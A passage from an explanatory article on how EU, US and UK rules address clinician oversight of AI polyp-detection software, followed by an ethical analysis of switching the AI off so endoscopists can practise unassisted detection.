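The European Union's AI Act deals with reliance on AI through human oversight and AI literacy. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The International Bar Association's *AI based medical devices* explains that these duties will probably apply to hospitals, which must also inform staff about human oversight.

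The Act's high-risk duties do not yet apply to AI in medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, amended the Act and, according to the law firm Cooley, postponed the duties for these devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Manufacturers can keep selling models already on the market by then without extra obligations, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

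These rules could change again. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reports that medical devices did not get the exemption the trade association had wanted. But Taylor Wessing, another law firm, notes that the Commission will be able to limit requirements that duplicate medical device law. In March, Medical Device Network described a separate Commission proposal to take medical devices out of the high-risk category.

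The literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since 2 February 2025. At first, organisations had to do their best to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since July's amendment, they must take measures to support AI literacy but do not have to guarantee that each person reaches a certain level (AI Campus, *EU AI Act*, 2026).

Neither the oversight duty nor the literacy duty requires clinicians to be tested without AI. A regulator could argue that overseeing CADe competently requires being able to recognise the polyps it misses. But a hospital could claim to comply by running a course on how the software works and when it fails.

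American and British regulators do not appear to set such a test either. The US Food and Drug Administration clears detection software as a medical device but does not license the doctors who use it. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates such software, while the General Medical Council requires doctors to keep their skills up to date and normally renews their licences every five years. That general duty plausibly covers unassisted detection for doctors who sometimes work without AI, but it does not specify how they should demonstrate this skill.

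Few hospitals seem to have set clear rules of their own. In Wolters Kluwer's *Clinicians and patients are calling for greater oversight in healthcare AI use*, only 27% of clinicians knew of a published AI policy at their workplace. Of those, 22% (about 6% of all clinicians surveyed) said the policy specified which responsibilities belong to clinicians and which to AI.

### Is it fair to patients to switch the AI off?

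The main ethical objection to AI-off practice is that some patients go without a tool that might have found their adenoma so that future patients have a more skilled doctor. How serious this is depends on how much the AI improves detection and how often doctors will need to work without it.

The unit in the earlier example performs 5,000 colonoscopies a year, 99% of them with AI. If it switched the AI off for another 5% as practice, 250 more patients would be examined without it. If AI raises the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points, doctors would miss adenomas in about 20 of these patients that they would have found with AI. At best, the practice would prevent a six-point drop in detection in the 50 examinations already done without AI, which would benefit three patients. If AI raises the detection rate by only 0.8 points, doctors would miss adenomas in two of the 250 patients because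 of the practice, and it might be worthwhile.

With a gain of 8.1 points, this amount of practice breaks even only if it prevents the entire six-point loss and doctors would otherwise lack AI for about 7% of their examinations (0.05 × 8.1 ÷ 6). Doctors who lack AI much more often already do plenty of unassisted work, as the Polish doctors did, and may need feedback on that work more than additional sessions.

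The calculation leaves out a possible benefit while the AI is on, because a doctor who still searches carefully will catch some polyps that the software misses. It also leaves out long outages and doctors' moves to clinics without AI. Even so, a unit with reliable, effective AI should probably try recorded cases and simulation before withholding AI from patients.

The opposing argument is that CADe is not yet standard care, so a careful examination without it is not substandard treatment. Olabintan and colleagues report that British hospitals have adopted CADe only to a limited extent, and professional bodies disagree about whether to recommend it. In their reply to the letters, Budzyń and colleagues point out that many observational studies found no improvement in detection with AI. This argument is reasonable now, but it would weaken if trials showed that CADe prevents cancers.

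The case for AI-off sessions is also weaker in a hospital that has already bought the software because it believes that patients benefit. Wachter argues that rejecting AI out of fear is "not a neutral decision", because patients then remain with a health system that already fails many of them. He is arguing against refusing AI altogether, but by the same reasoning a hospital should have to show that each AI-off session achieves something.

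Doctors should at least tell patients when they plan to switch off CADe for practice. This extends the view of Olabintan and colleagues, who think endoscopists should explain how and why they use it. Some patients would refuse, and those who agreed might differ from them in age or risk, which would complicate any audit based on their results.

Doctors could practise with less risk to patients if the software kept running with its marks hidden. The doctor would inspect one section of the bowel unaided, then view the software's marks for that section and go back for anything missed before moving on. The doctor would get immediate feedback, and the patient would keep most of the benefit of AI, though the examination would take slightly longer. This would not fully reproduce working without AI, because a doctor who knows that the marks are coming may search less carefully, as Du-Crow and colleagues'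 participants did.
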